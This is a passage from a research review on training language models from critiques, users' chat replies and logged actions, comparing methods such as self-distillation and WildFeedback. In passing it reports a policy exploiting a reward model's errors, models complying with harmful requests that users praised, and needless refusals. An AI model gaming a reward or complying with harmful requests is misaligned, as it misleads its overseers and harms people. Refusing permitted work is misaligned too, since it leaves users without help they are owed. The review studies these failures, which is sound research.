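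In the running example, the user would identify the extra length exactly in a critique but would not mention the wrong figure, because the user didn't notice it. A critic paid to check the summary against the report could find that error.

Developers also train models on general rules. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) credits Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, with showing that models can evaluate outputs against written principles. One sentence from a person can then affect thousands of answers, but a model interprets it in each case.

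### Commissioned critiques and rewrites

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected critiques from more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. Each person wrote 2–10 sentences about how helpful an answer was. They began with one of five set phrases, from "The response is not helpful" to "The response is perfectly helpful", so every critique contains a rating as well as an explanation. The annotators could look up facts online but couldn't use language models. Three to five people critiqued each answer. As with the HelpSteer2 ratings, the researchers kept only the three that agreed most closely, because the outliers they read tended to be mistaken.

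Other annotators then used the critiques to rewrite the answers. The researchers skipped answers that most critics had called perfect, because there was nothing to fix, and those that most had called unhelpful, because they needed replacing entirely. In the early rounds, editors often ignored the critiques and made the changes they thought were needed. These edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the critiques lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest this is partly because deleting text is easier than writing it.

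A rewrite shows an acceptable answer in full, but it doesn't show which parts the editor checked. If an editor cuts a five-sentence summary to three sentences and leaves in a wrong figure, the record looks the same as if they had checked the figure and approved it.

### Scoring the critique and discarding it

Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much they compress written feedback. The methods that compress it most turn a verbal judgment into a single number. A sentiment classifier, for example, reduces "too long" to −1, and the policy then has to find out by trial and error that shorter summaries score higher.

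Text can help train a reward model even when the policy receives only that model's score. Ye and Benton (2026) studied this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, for tasks where expert judgments are good but scarce. Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. It discussed the merits of short stories by a much weaker model, Qwen3-8B, and then scored each one. They trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B to write similar assessments and used its scores as the reward. Every few hundred training steps, they collected expert assessments of the policy's latest stories and retrained the reward model on them.

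The upper benchmark was a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. The new method matched it with about a third as many. A version that started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 per round achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer assessments than the benchmark.

The researchers also trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, using as many assessments as in their largest run. In every round, the policy began to exploit this reward model's errors within 200 steps, and further training made the stories worse in the expert's judgment. Training on the written feedback alone worked as well as using both feedback and scores. This is good evidence for the value of written feedback, but the score-only reward model also produced its score without first writing an assessment, which may explain part of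 the difference. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

### Revising the answer and imitating the revision

A model that understands a critique can use it to write a better answer, which then becomes training data. In 2022, most models couldn't use critiques this way. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT to remove up to three specific offensive words from a sentence. Only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time.

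*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) describes a three-step method for training a model on written critiques. The model first writes several revisions after seeing the prompt, its first answer and the critique. A selection step then picks the revision that incorporates the most feedback. Finally, fine-tuning teaches the model to write that revision from the prompt alone. In summarization, this method worked better than fine-tuning on summaries written by people, and adding comparison feedback improved the results further.

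Training a model to imitate the chosen revision raises the probability of everything in it. If the user's critique leads to a three-sentence summary that still contains the wrong figure, the model learns to write three sentences and to include that figure.

A model can also learn too little from a revision that changes only a few words. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the HelpSteer3 rewrites, it often returned the original answer unchanged. They suspect this happened because the training loss counts every token, and copying the original gets most of the tokens right. They therefore built preference pairs that ranked a good edit above an unchanged copy.

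Newer methods check whether the revision is an improvement. Many of them build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more probable. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds to the group a revised version of each answer, written with the help of a critique. Training then makes the revision more or less probable as a response to the original prompt, depending on whether it scores above or below the group average.

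They used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate people, for example by playing a fictional character or a student who makes mistakes. A language model wrote the critiques. The trained model averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 with GRPO alone and 0.533 before training. GRPO alone did better on two of the tasks, literary role-play and students' mistakes.

### Training on answers together with their critiques

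Luo and colleagues don't need a revision at all. Their "feedback-conditional policy" receives the critique before the prompt and learns to write the answer that the critique was about. Bad answers are useful for this, because each comes with a description of what is wrong with it. With enough data, the policy becomes

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(c | x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and c the critique. The last term is the probability that this answer would receive this critique. To get good answers from the trained model, a developer puts praise in front of the prompt.

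Suppose the starting model writes a three-sentence summary 20% of the time and a five-sentence one 80% of the time, and 90% of the short summaries and 5% of the long ones receive the comment "clear and the right length". Then 18% of all summaries are short and have this comment, and 4% are long and have it. If the developer puts the comment before the prompt, the trained model writes three sentences 82% of the time (0.18 / 0.22).

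The method teaches models to respond to the critique. The trained model solved 68.5% of one set of math problems when the prompt began with praise and 17.1% when it began with a description of an incoherent answer. In a second stage, the researchers added praise to the start of new prompts, collected new critiques of the model's answers and trained the model on them.

GPT-5-nano wrote the critiques and also produced the scores used as the reward for a GRPO baseline. The two methods performed almost equally on five math benchmarks, at 38.7% for critiques and 38.4% for scores. Critiques may have less of an advantage in math, because a score loses less information when answers are simply right or wrong. In another comparison, accuracy rose from 27.0% before training to 32.8% with critiques in the style of an ordinary user and 35.3% with critiques in the style of a professional reviewer.

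When the feedback praised answers for being concise, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues think this happened because short answers attracted more of this praise, which made the next round of answers even shorter. They stopped answers from getting shorter by filtering out comments about length, but a developer who did the same would lose the summary user's only complaint, which was about length.

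The method also depends on the praise being deserved. If users praise summaries that contain wrong figures, the policy learns to associate such summaries with praise.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation trains a model to answer as it would have answered had it already seen the feedback. The method keeps the full text of the feedback and also estimates which words in the answer it applies to. The model first answers the prompt as usual. The training software then calculates how probable each token of that answer is under two conditions, with and without the feedback in the prompt. The signal for each token is

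log p(token | prompt, feedback) − log p(token | prompt)

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. A positive signal means that the model would have been more likely to write the token if it had known the feedback, so training makes the token more probable. A negative signal makes it less probable. The method needs neither a reward model nor a revised answer.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced this version of the method. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applied it to users' replies. In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies "I said YES or NO only."

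The probabilities in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Possible next token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "YES" at the start | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| A comma after "YES" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| Stopping after "YES" | 0.35 | 0.95 | +1.00 |

The reply hardly changes the probability of "YES", which was a valid answer. Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, where the model started to add words that the user had ruled out. A thumbs-down would normally have penalized "YES" too.

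The model didn't actually stop after "YES", so the last row matters only in the full version of the method, which compares every possible next token:

loss = Σ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here f is the feedback, y₍<t₎ is the answer before position t, and the sum runs over all positions. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a version that needs less compute because it is computed from only the tokens the model wrote, and it gives the same update on average. In both versions, the predictions made with the feedback are a fixed target. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

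If the user complained that the summary should have had three sentences, the strongest negative signal would probably come where the fourth sentence starts. The wrong figure would get little or no signal. If the user instead wrote "one of the figures is wrong", the model might find the figure itself, because the report is in the prompt. Hübotter and colleagues show a similar case in which Qwen3-8B was asked for code that returns the numbers from 1 to n. After the feedback "Don't include n", the model assigned negative signals to the part of its code that caused the problem, without having seen a corrected version.

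Their main test of rich feedback used programming problems. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, so no person wrote it. Self-distillation reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Self-distillation can also learn from a problem on which every attempt fails, whereas GRPO learns nothing because no attempt scores above the average. The benefit grew with model size, which makes sense because the method relies on the model to understand the feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues also report improvements from training on real users' replies.

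This reliance is also a weakness because the model is trained on its own interpretation of the feedback. If it misinterprets a critique, training reinforces the error.

### Matching the critique to the answer

Kara and Ersoy (2026, *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*) tested which kind of feedback text works best for self-distillation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on difficult math problems in three ways: GRPO with a reward for a correct final answer, self-distillation with a reference solution as the feedback, and self-distillation with a critique that followed the model's own solution step by step. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques using the reference solution.

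The step-by-step critiques led to 35.8% accuracy, compared with 30.6% for reference solutions and 19.7% for GRPO with the correct-or-incorrect reward. The 16-point lead over GRPO probably overstates the benefit, because the test set had only 30 problems and the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its results on those same problems. At the end of training, the lead was about 8 points.

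The token-level signals suggest why the critiques worked better. A reference solution usually differs from the model's in approach and wording. When the model had seen one, it assigned lower probabilities to almost everything in its original solution, including correct steps. With a step-by-step critique, the negative signals clustered around the mistake.

The signal depended on how the critic wrote. The best critiques repeated the correct steps word for word and replaced the first wrong step with a right one. If the critic only wrote "This step is correct", the signal for that step turned negative, because the original wording was missing from the feedback. If the critic quoted the mistake before correcting it, the signal for the mistake was mostly positive. Kara and Ersoy think this is because language models tend to repeat text they have just seen.

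People tend to quote the mistake they are criticizing. A manager might write "you put 4.2 million, but the report has 2.4 million", which is clear to a human reader, but a model trained on the comment could learn to write 4.2 million again. A developer could have another model rewrite such comments before training, but the rewriting could change their meaning.

### How much words add to a score

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with a plain verdict, without training the model. The model had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, it received either the message "The answer is wrong!" or an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer but wasn't allowed to reveal it. The table compares the result for Llama 4 Maverick on a set of competition math problems with the results of the training studies.

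| Study | Who or what wrote the feedback | With text | With scores or verdicts alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, given the correct answer | 73% | 47% |
| Kara and Ersoy | QwQ-32B, given a reference solution | 36% | 20% |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Software that ran the code | 49% | 41% |
| Sun and colleagues | A language model acting as judge | 0.73 | 0.68 |
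| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | 38.7% | 38.4% |

Text did better in every comparison, but by very different amounts. The two largest gaps come from studies in which the critic had the correct answer. Such a critic can reveal part of the solution, while a verdict shows only whether the attempt was right. In the study by Luo and colleagues, where the same model produced both the critiques and the scores from its own reading, the gap almost disappeared. The advantage of text therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the critic knows something that the model doesn't. Users often know such things, for instance what their manager likes. But none of these comparisons used feedback written by people, so they provide only indirect evidence about human critiques.

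Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured what each part of a critique contributes. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into good answers, such as a changed name or a reversed comparison, and write three comments on each error with different amounts of detail. Two models then tried to improve the answers, again without any training. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

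| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each extra detail helped, and the weaker model benefited far more. The stronger model fixed most errors without any feedback. A strong model might also correct the figure in the summary if simply asked to improve its answer, because it can check the report, but it couldn't check for a preference that the user had never mentioned.

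The same study suggests that some evaluations underestimate written feedback. The researchers took 205 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed the inserted error only when it had feedback. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the corrected answer with the one that still contained the error. It preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. An evaluation that relies on a model judge will miss the benefit of a critique if the judge can't detect the error that the critique removed.

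### What critiques leave unclear or unstated

A critique often doesn't show how widely it applies. "Too long" could be about this summary, every summary written for the same manager, or everything the model writes for this user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they collected critical remarks from real conversations. In one, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan, but other users who ask for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one. A model classified 47.9% of the remarks as ones that should apply to all future users with the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. This classification separates personal remarks from general ones, but it doesn't show whether the user meant a personal remark to apply to later requests.

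Training can unintentionally turn a request about one response into a lasting change in the model's behavior. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and self-distillation makes informal words such as "Hey" less probable. Although the user asked about only one email, the researchers describe the result as a model that will write more formally when the user needs help with work emails in the future.

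If the user's original prompt mentions the manager, training can connect short summaries with managers. If the manager appears only in the critique, both self-distillation and imitation of a revision teach the model to write short summaries in response to a prompt that doesn't mention a manager.

People also can't put everything they know into words. An editor may recognize a good summary immediately and still struggle to write rules for one. Ye and Benton ran a rough test of this, using a model as the expert. It wrote a rubric, or set of grading instructions, from ten examples of its own grading. Training with such rubrics achieved at most 35% of the possible improvement, even after several rewrites, while training the reward model on thousands of individual judgments achieved 80–100%. The judgments evidently contained a lot that the reward model couldn't get from the rubric, though some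 of the difference may have arisen because Qwen3-8B was bad at following rubrics.

Single critiques are incomplete too. Wang and colleagues gave their editors feedback from three people because different critics noticed different problems, even when they agreed on how good the answer was overall.

### Wrong critiques and ignored ones

None of the training methods checks whether a critique is true. If a user wrongly insists that a correct figure should be 4.7 million and the model accepts the claim, self-distillation will make the correct figure less probable. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which misleading feedback led models into errors. The newer experiments provide little evidence about this danger because researchers took care to avoid it. Kara and Ersoy, for example, used only problems that their critic could solve, and the HelpSteer3 team removed the critiques that disagreed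 most with the others. Removing outliers protects against one careless critic, but it would also remove the critique of the only critic who noticed a wrong figure.

Models don't always use correct feedback. Jiang and colleagues tested several leading models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of them stopped improving before they reached the accuracy that using all the good feedback would have given them. On the competition math problems, even the best were 15–25% short after ten attempts. The researchers had another model classify the remaining errors of two versions of Claude 3.7. Depending on the test, it attributed 63–100% of them to failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to bad feedback.

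The cause is still unclear. The researchers found no link with how confident the model was, how familiar the topic was or how many steps the problem required. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 new answers and discarding any that had already proved wrong helped, but it didn't close the gap.

More recent models may be better at using feedback. In the 2026 experiment with inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of them when the feedback explained how. That test was easier than the one in the 2025 study, where the critic had to keep the answer secret. The much smaller Qwen3-8B left about a fifth of the errors unfixed with the same kind of feedback.

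## What users' replies reveal in conversation

Paid annotators and language models write critiques on request, but chatbot users write similar remarks unprompted, because complaining is often the quickest way to get a better answer. If a user replies to a summary with "I asked for three sentences", the conversation log stores the complaint right after the summary. Logs contain huge numbers of such remarks, but also many messages unrelated to the previous answer, and nobody has labeled which are which.

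### Kinds of reply

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort remarks about the model's last answer into five categories. The examples here show how the user might respond to the five-sentence summary.

| Category | What the user does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive feedback | Thanks the model or confirms that it did well | "Great, thanks!" |
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again | "Please summarize the report for my manager in three sentences." |
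| Make aware with correction | Points out a fault and how to fix it | "That's too long. Cut it to three sentences." |
| Make aware without correction | Points out only that something is wrong | "That's not what I asked for." |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Which year are these figures for?" |

The last four count as negative, although a request for clarification suggests that the answer was at least going in the right direction. The user says outright that the summary is too long only in the correction, and doesn't mention the wrong figure in any of the examples. The question about the year might lead the model to recheck the report and find the error, but only by luck.

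A follow-up such as "Now write a subject line for the email" fits none of these categories. The user may be happy with the summary or may plan to shorten it by hand. Don-Yehiya and colleagues adapted their scheme from an older one that had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on. They dropped that category because it applies only when someone has already marked the error. A user who overlooks a wrong figure in the summary and asks for a subject line therefore leaves no feedback under their scheme.

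Researchers also disagree about what follow-up questions mean. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats a relevant follow-up question as "positive engagement" because it shows the user is interested. The question about the year could therefore lower the summary's score in one dataset and raise it in another.

### From a message to a training signal

The translation step usually begins with a language model that reads the conversation and labels each user message. The developer can then use the polarity of the label or the content of the message.

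Using polarity means treating answers that drew praise as good and answers that drew complaints as bad, for instance when training with KTO. Peng and colleagues use four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and discard messages too ambiguous to classify. Their reward model estimates the probability that an answer belongs above each of levels 1, 2 and 3, then adds 1 to the sum of these probabilities to get the score. An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 2.3.

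*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the content of users' replies to build 20,281 preference pairs. The conversations came from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. When a user was dissatisfied, the answer that caused it became the dispreferred one in a pair. GPT-4 then summarized what the user seemed to want, such as concise and direct answers, and wrote the preferred answer with that summary as an instruction. Because some users want harmful content, GPT-4 was also instructed to keep the answer safe.

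In the running example, the complaint would produce a preference for three-sentence summaries. GPT-4 might correct the figure while rewriting the summary, but nothing in the user's reply would prompt it to.

Self-distillation skips the labeling step and can use any next message as is. Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL system uses both the polarity and the content of the message.

### How reliably models recognize feedback

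Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of them independently labeled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact category. Even with examples in their instructions, annotators would probably not agree perfectly, because many messages are borderline. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' examples, a user asks how a chatbot works and then whether they could build it on their own computer. The follow-up could be a request for clarification or a new question.

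GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much worse than the human labelers. Liu and colleagues gave it a new prompt with worked examples and measured its accuracy.

| Task | Short excerpts | Full conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback or no feedback | 81.1% | 41.6% |
| Positive, negative or none | 60.2% | 55.4% |
| Exact category | 47.4% | 49.0% |

For full conversations, accuracy is lowest on the easiest task, detecting feedback. This is odd, because a model that correctly labels a message "negative" has also correctly identified it as feedback. The researchers presumably scored the tasks differently. In their scoring of detection, the model found 36% of all the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were really feedback. For every 100 real pieces of feedback, it would therefore miss 64 and wrongly flag about 23 other messages.

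Giving a model a clear list of feedback categories helps it find feedback in users' replies. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model only to find text that revealed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the 101 that a person had marked. It often picked the user's original request. With the five categories in the prompt, it found 58 of the 101, along with 76 passages that the person hadn't marked.

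Larger models are better at recognizing satisfaction and dissatisfaction in users' replies. GPT-4o's labels for WildFeedback had a kappa of 0.69 with human experts for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which Shi and colleagues describe as similar to human performance. Better models will probably miss less of this feedback, but they can't settle cases where people disagree.

### What real logs contain

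Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely, even for WildChat alone. Peng and colleagues used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages as negative (17%), positive (1%) or neutral (82%). Most of the neutral ones were new requests. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), about 36% of follow-ups were new attempts at the same request with some feedback. In the 34 WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labeled by hand, the share was over 90%.

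Part of the difference comes from how the studies define feedback. Peng and colleagues count only messages that express an opinion of the answer, while Liu and colleagues also count rephrased requests and questions about missing information. Their sample is also very small.

The studies agree more closely that feedback becomes common later in a conversation. Liu and colleagues found it in 85 of the 86 WildChat messages from the fifth turn onward, and Jin and colleagues classified 83% of user messages after the fifth turn as new attempts with feedback. Users who get what they need early tend to leave, so long conversations probably overrepresent people who are still trying, and the increase in feedback doesn't necessarily mean that answers get worse.

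Most feedback is negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 174,000 examples from a million conversations and found roughly 15 negative ones for every positive one. They point out that users can get a better answer by correcting a model but gain little practical benefit from thanking it.

When users do praise a response, it can still be a bad one. Liu and colleagues used software to score the toxicity of requests from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection in which many users were testing models. From each collection, they scored 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found users thanking models for complying with requests that the models should have refused. Some LMSYS users praised a model to get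 it to go further with a harmful task.

Complaints can also train a model to comply when it should refuse, because some users object to correct refusals. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints in a dataset of 186,000 labeled answers. When they trained a small reward model without these corrections, its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90% to 29%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal rose from 72% to 97%. Errors in about 0.3% of the data had taught the model to favor compliance in both situations.

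Most complaints do not appear to be about refusals. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

### Two studies with different results

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers, one using only the original request and the other also using the old answer and the user's complaint. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 to imitate each set. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions that people wrote for the benchmark, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests from real users. A language model judged the answers on both.

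| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on long questions. Training with KTO, using only whether the feedback was positive or negative, left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS conversations and to 24.3 with WildChat conversations.

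Kleine Buening and colleagues got a more encouraging result with self-distillation. They trained four models on about 14,000 original WildFeedback conversations, with around 50,000 user follow-ups, and did not use the preferred answers that GPT-4 had written. The table gives each model's scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B-SFT | Olmo3-7B-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
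| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| Arena-Hard (math and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

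Scores rose in 15 of the 20 cases, though many of the gains were tiny. Only Qwen3-4B's score in math and coding fell by more than 0.1 points. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from imitating them.

Selecting conversations carefully helped but wasn't essential. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, its AlpacaEval score still rose to 50.7, though its math and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Random conversations may work partly because unrelated follow-ups have little effect. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email and then asks "What is 27*4?", and the training signal is close to zero throughout the email.

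### Why the results differ

The two studies use different baselines, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare each model with itself before training. Liu and colleagues ask whether complaints add anything to the answers of a stronger model, which is a harder test. In six of their eight results with complaints, the model scored higher after training than before. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't report a run with the replies shuffled between conversations, which would show how much of the gain depends on what users wrote.

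The methods also differ in that Liu and colleagues' models could learn unrelated changes from the rewritten answers, whereas self-distillation has no rewrite to copy. Self-distillation does depend on how well the model can interpret the reply, and the Qwen3 and Olmo3 models are much newer than Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The smaller gains for the Olmo3 models and the decline for Qwen3-4B suggest that this ability still matters.

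The benchmarks may be the main reason for the poor results. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which could lower its scores on WildBench, where requests already spell out what the user wants. A judge that doesn't see the complaint may also underrate an answer that addresses it. GPT-4o-mini answered the LMSYS requests both with and without the complaint. A reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time when it didn't see the complaint, and 48% of the time when it did. Hiding the complaint from the judge therefore explains much of the poor result, but the complaint still gave no advantage over a fresh attempt by a strong model.

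In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues attributed more of the problem to the judges. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, limited to those that should apply to anyone making the same request, and had models revise the answers with and without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26%. As with the inserted errors in the same study, a stronger model acting as judge often failed to recognize the better revision. When only the revision written with the complaint fixed the issue, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

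These results are weaker than they seem, because another language model judged whether each issue was fixed. Its agreement with human annotators (kappa) was 0.81 on artificial errors but only 0.24 on real conversations. The study also didn't train any models on the revisions it tested.

### Later training studies

Jin and colleagues ran a comparison without the stronger teacher. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote its own answers, either with the user's feedback or from scratch, and was then trained with DPO on pairs of rewrites and originals. In a test that simulated how particular WildChat users would judge the answers, the version trained with feedback beat ChatGPT's original answers 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the version trained without it. The differences were much smaller on two standard benchmarks that don't account for the individual user, with scores of 35.2 against 34.7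 on AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) and 51.2 against 50.0 on Arena-Hard. This would be expected if much of what replies contain is about what a particular user wants.

Users' replies guided the rewritten answers, but Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored below the original answer. With this filtering, the method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it.

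WildFeedback had similar results. Training Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, on the pairs with GPT-4's answers raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 34.9. But a dataset of similar size that used GPT-4's answers and judgments, with no user feedback, raised it to 32.5, and for Qwen 2 that dataset did slightly better than WildFeedback, so most of the improvement probably came from GPT-4. In another version, each model wrote its own answers, with and without the summary of the user's wishes. WildFeedback then did better than the other dataset for all three models tested, by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

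Polarity can also be enough if developers use it differently. Peng and colleagues used their reward model to score new answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during DPO training. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model. When they instead generated all the answers before training, the average rose only to 58.6. That may help explain why KTO did so little for Vicuna, which was trained directly on other models' old answers.

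### One reply, several requests

A single message can mix a correction with other requests. Suppose the user writes, "I asked for three sentences. Mention the Leeds office, and write a subject line too." *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits such messages into parts and compares each part with the original request. A "fix" is something every valid answer to the request needed, such as the three-sentence limit. A "spec" is an optional refinement, such as the Leeds office. Anything else, including the subject line, has no effect on training.

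Only the fixes change the model's default behavior, through self-distillation. The specs are used to train a second set of weights, which takes a request and a draft answer and either keeps the draft or suggests a refinement. This way, the model doesn't start mentioning the Leeds office in every summary. However, the same base model sorts the parts, and if it misclassifies a personal preference as a requirement, training will apply that preference to everyone.

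### Silence, changed minds and missed errors

A user who leaves after reading the model's response gives no reply to label. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback had no follow-up, so Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't use them. Reading a conversation also doesn't reliably show whether the user finished their task, and it's even harder to work out why they left. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether WildChat users had completed their tasks and agreed only 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.25. Many disagreements were about conversations with no clear task, such as one where the user just said "Hi".

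A new request can be just as ambiguous. The user's original message set the three-sentence limit, so a complaint about length clearly identifies a fault. But suppose the user had asked only for "a summary" and then wrote "make it three sentences". Perhaps a good assistant should have known that managers like short summaries, or the user may have decided on three sentences only after seeing five. The log would be the same in both cases, and self-distillation would make long summaries less likely in both, because the message is clearly related to the answer. Liu and colleagues add that users sometimes want to revise an earlier answer, while their method assumes that feedback is always about the latest one.

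Asking users directly can reveal dissatisfaction they didn't put into words. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses conversations in which people marked the ChatGPT answers that had dissatisfied them. About 18% of the 824 user messages came right after such an answer, and the researchers labeled all of these as dissatisfied, whether or not the wording showed it. Asking would identify a user who disliked the long summary but politely moved on, though it wouldn't expose the wrong figure if the user hadn't noticed it.

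Some methods would even count that error as approved. Peng and colleagues found about 12,000 extra positive examples by relabeling ambiguous messages that appeared near praise on the same topic. They assumed these messages were also positive, and judged that this held in 90% of the 20 cases they checked. If the user asked for a small change to the summary and then wrote "perfect, thanks", this rule could label both versions as good answers, even though both contain the wrong figure.

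## What users' actions reveal: edits, acceptance, copying and reading

A user who leaves without replying to a model's answer may still have edited it, pasted it into an email or spent a minute rereading one sentence. Software can log these actions as implicit feedback with no extra effort from the user, but developers have to work out what each action implies about the answer.

This problem first arose in search engines. In 2002, Thorsten Joachims described how to train them on users' clicks, but clicks depend heavily on where a result appears on the page. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) corrects for this position bias by giving more weight to clicks on results that people are less likely to look at. If people look at the top result 90% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time, a click on the top result counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a click on the fifth as 1/0.3,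 or about 3.3. *Query Chains* treats clicks as comparisons instead of absolute judgments. If a user clicks on the third result, it probably looked better than the two above it.

Chat products have few clicks to learn from. They usually show one answer instead of a list, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* notes that users seldom follow the links in that answer. Clicks on links are also hard to interpret, since the user might be interested in the source or might distrust the answer.

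### Edits

An edit shows where the user saw a fault and what they wanted instead. If a user deletes two sentences from a five-sentence summary meant for their manager, the log contains both versions. The user also has a reason to edit carefully, because their manager will read the result. But editing takes effort, so people do it only when they expect the improvement to be worth it. An unedited answer may be perfect, may have faults too small to bother fixing, or may be so bad that the user gave up and wrote their own.

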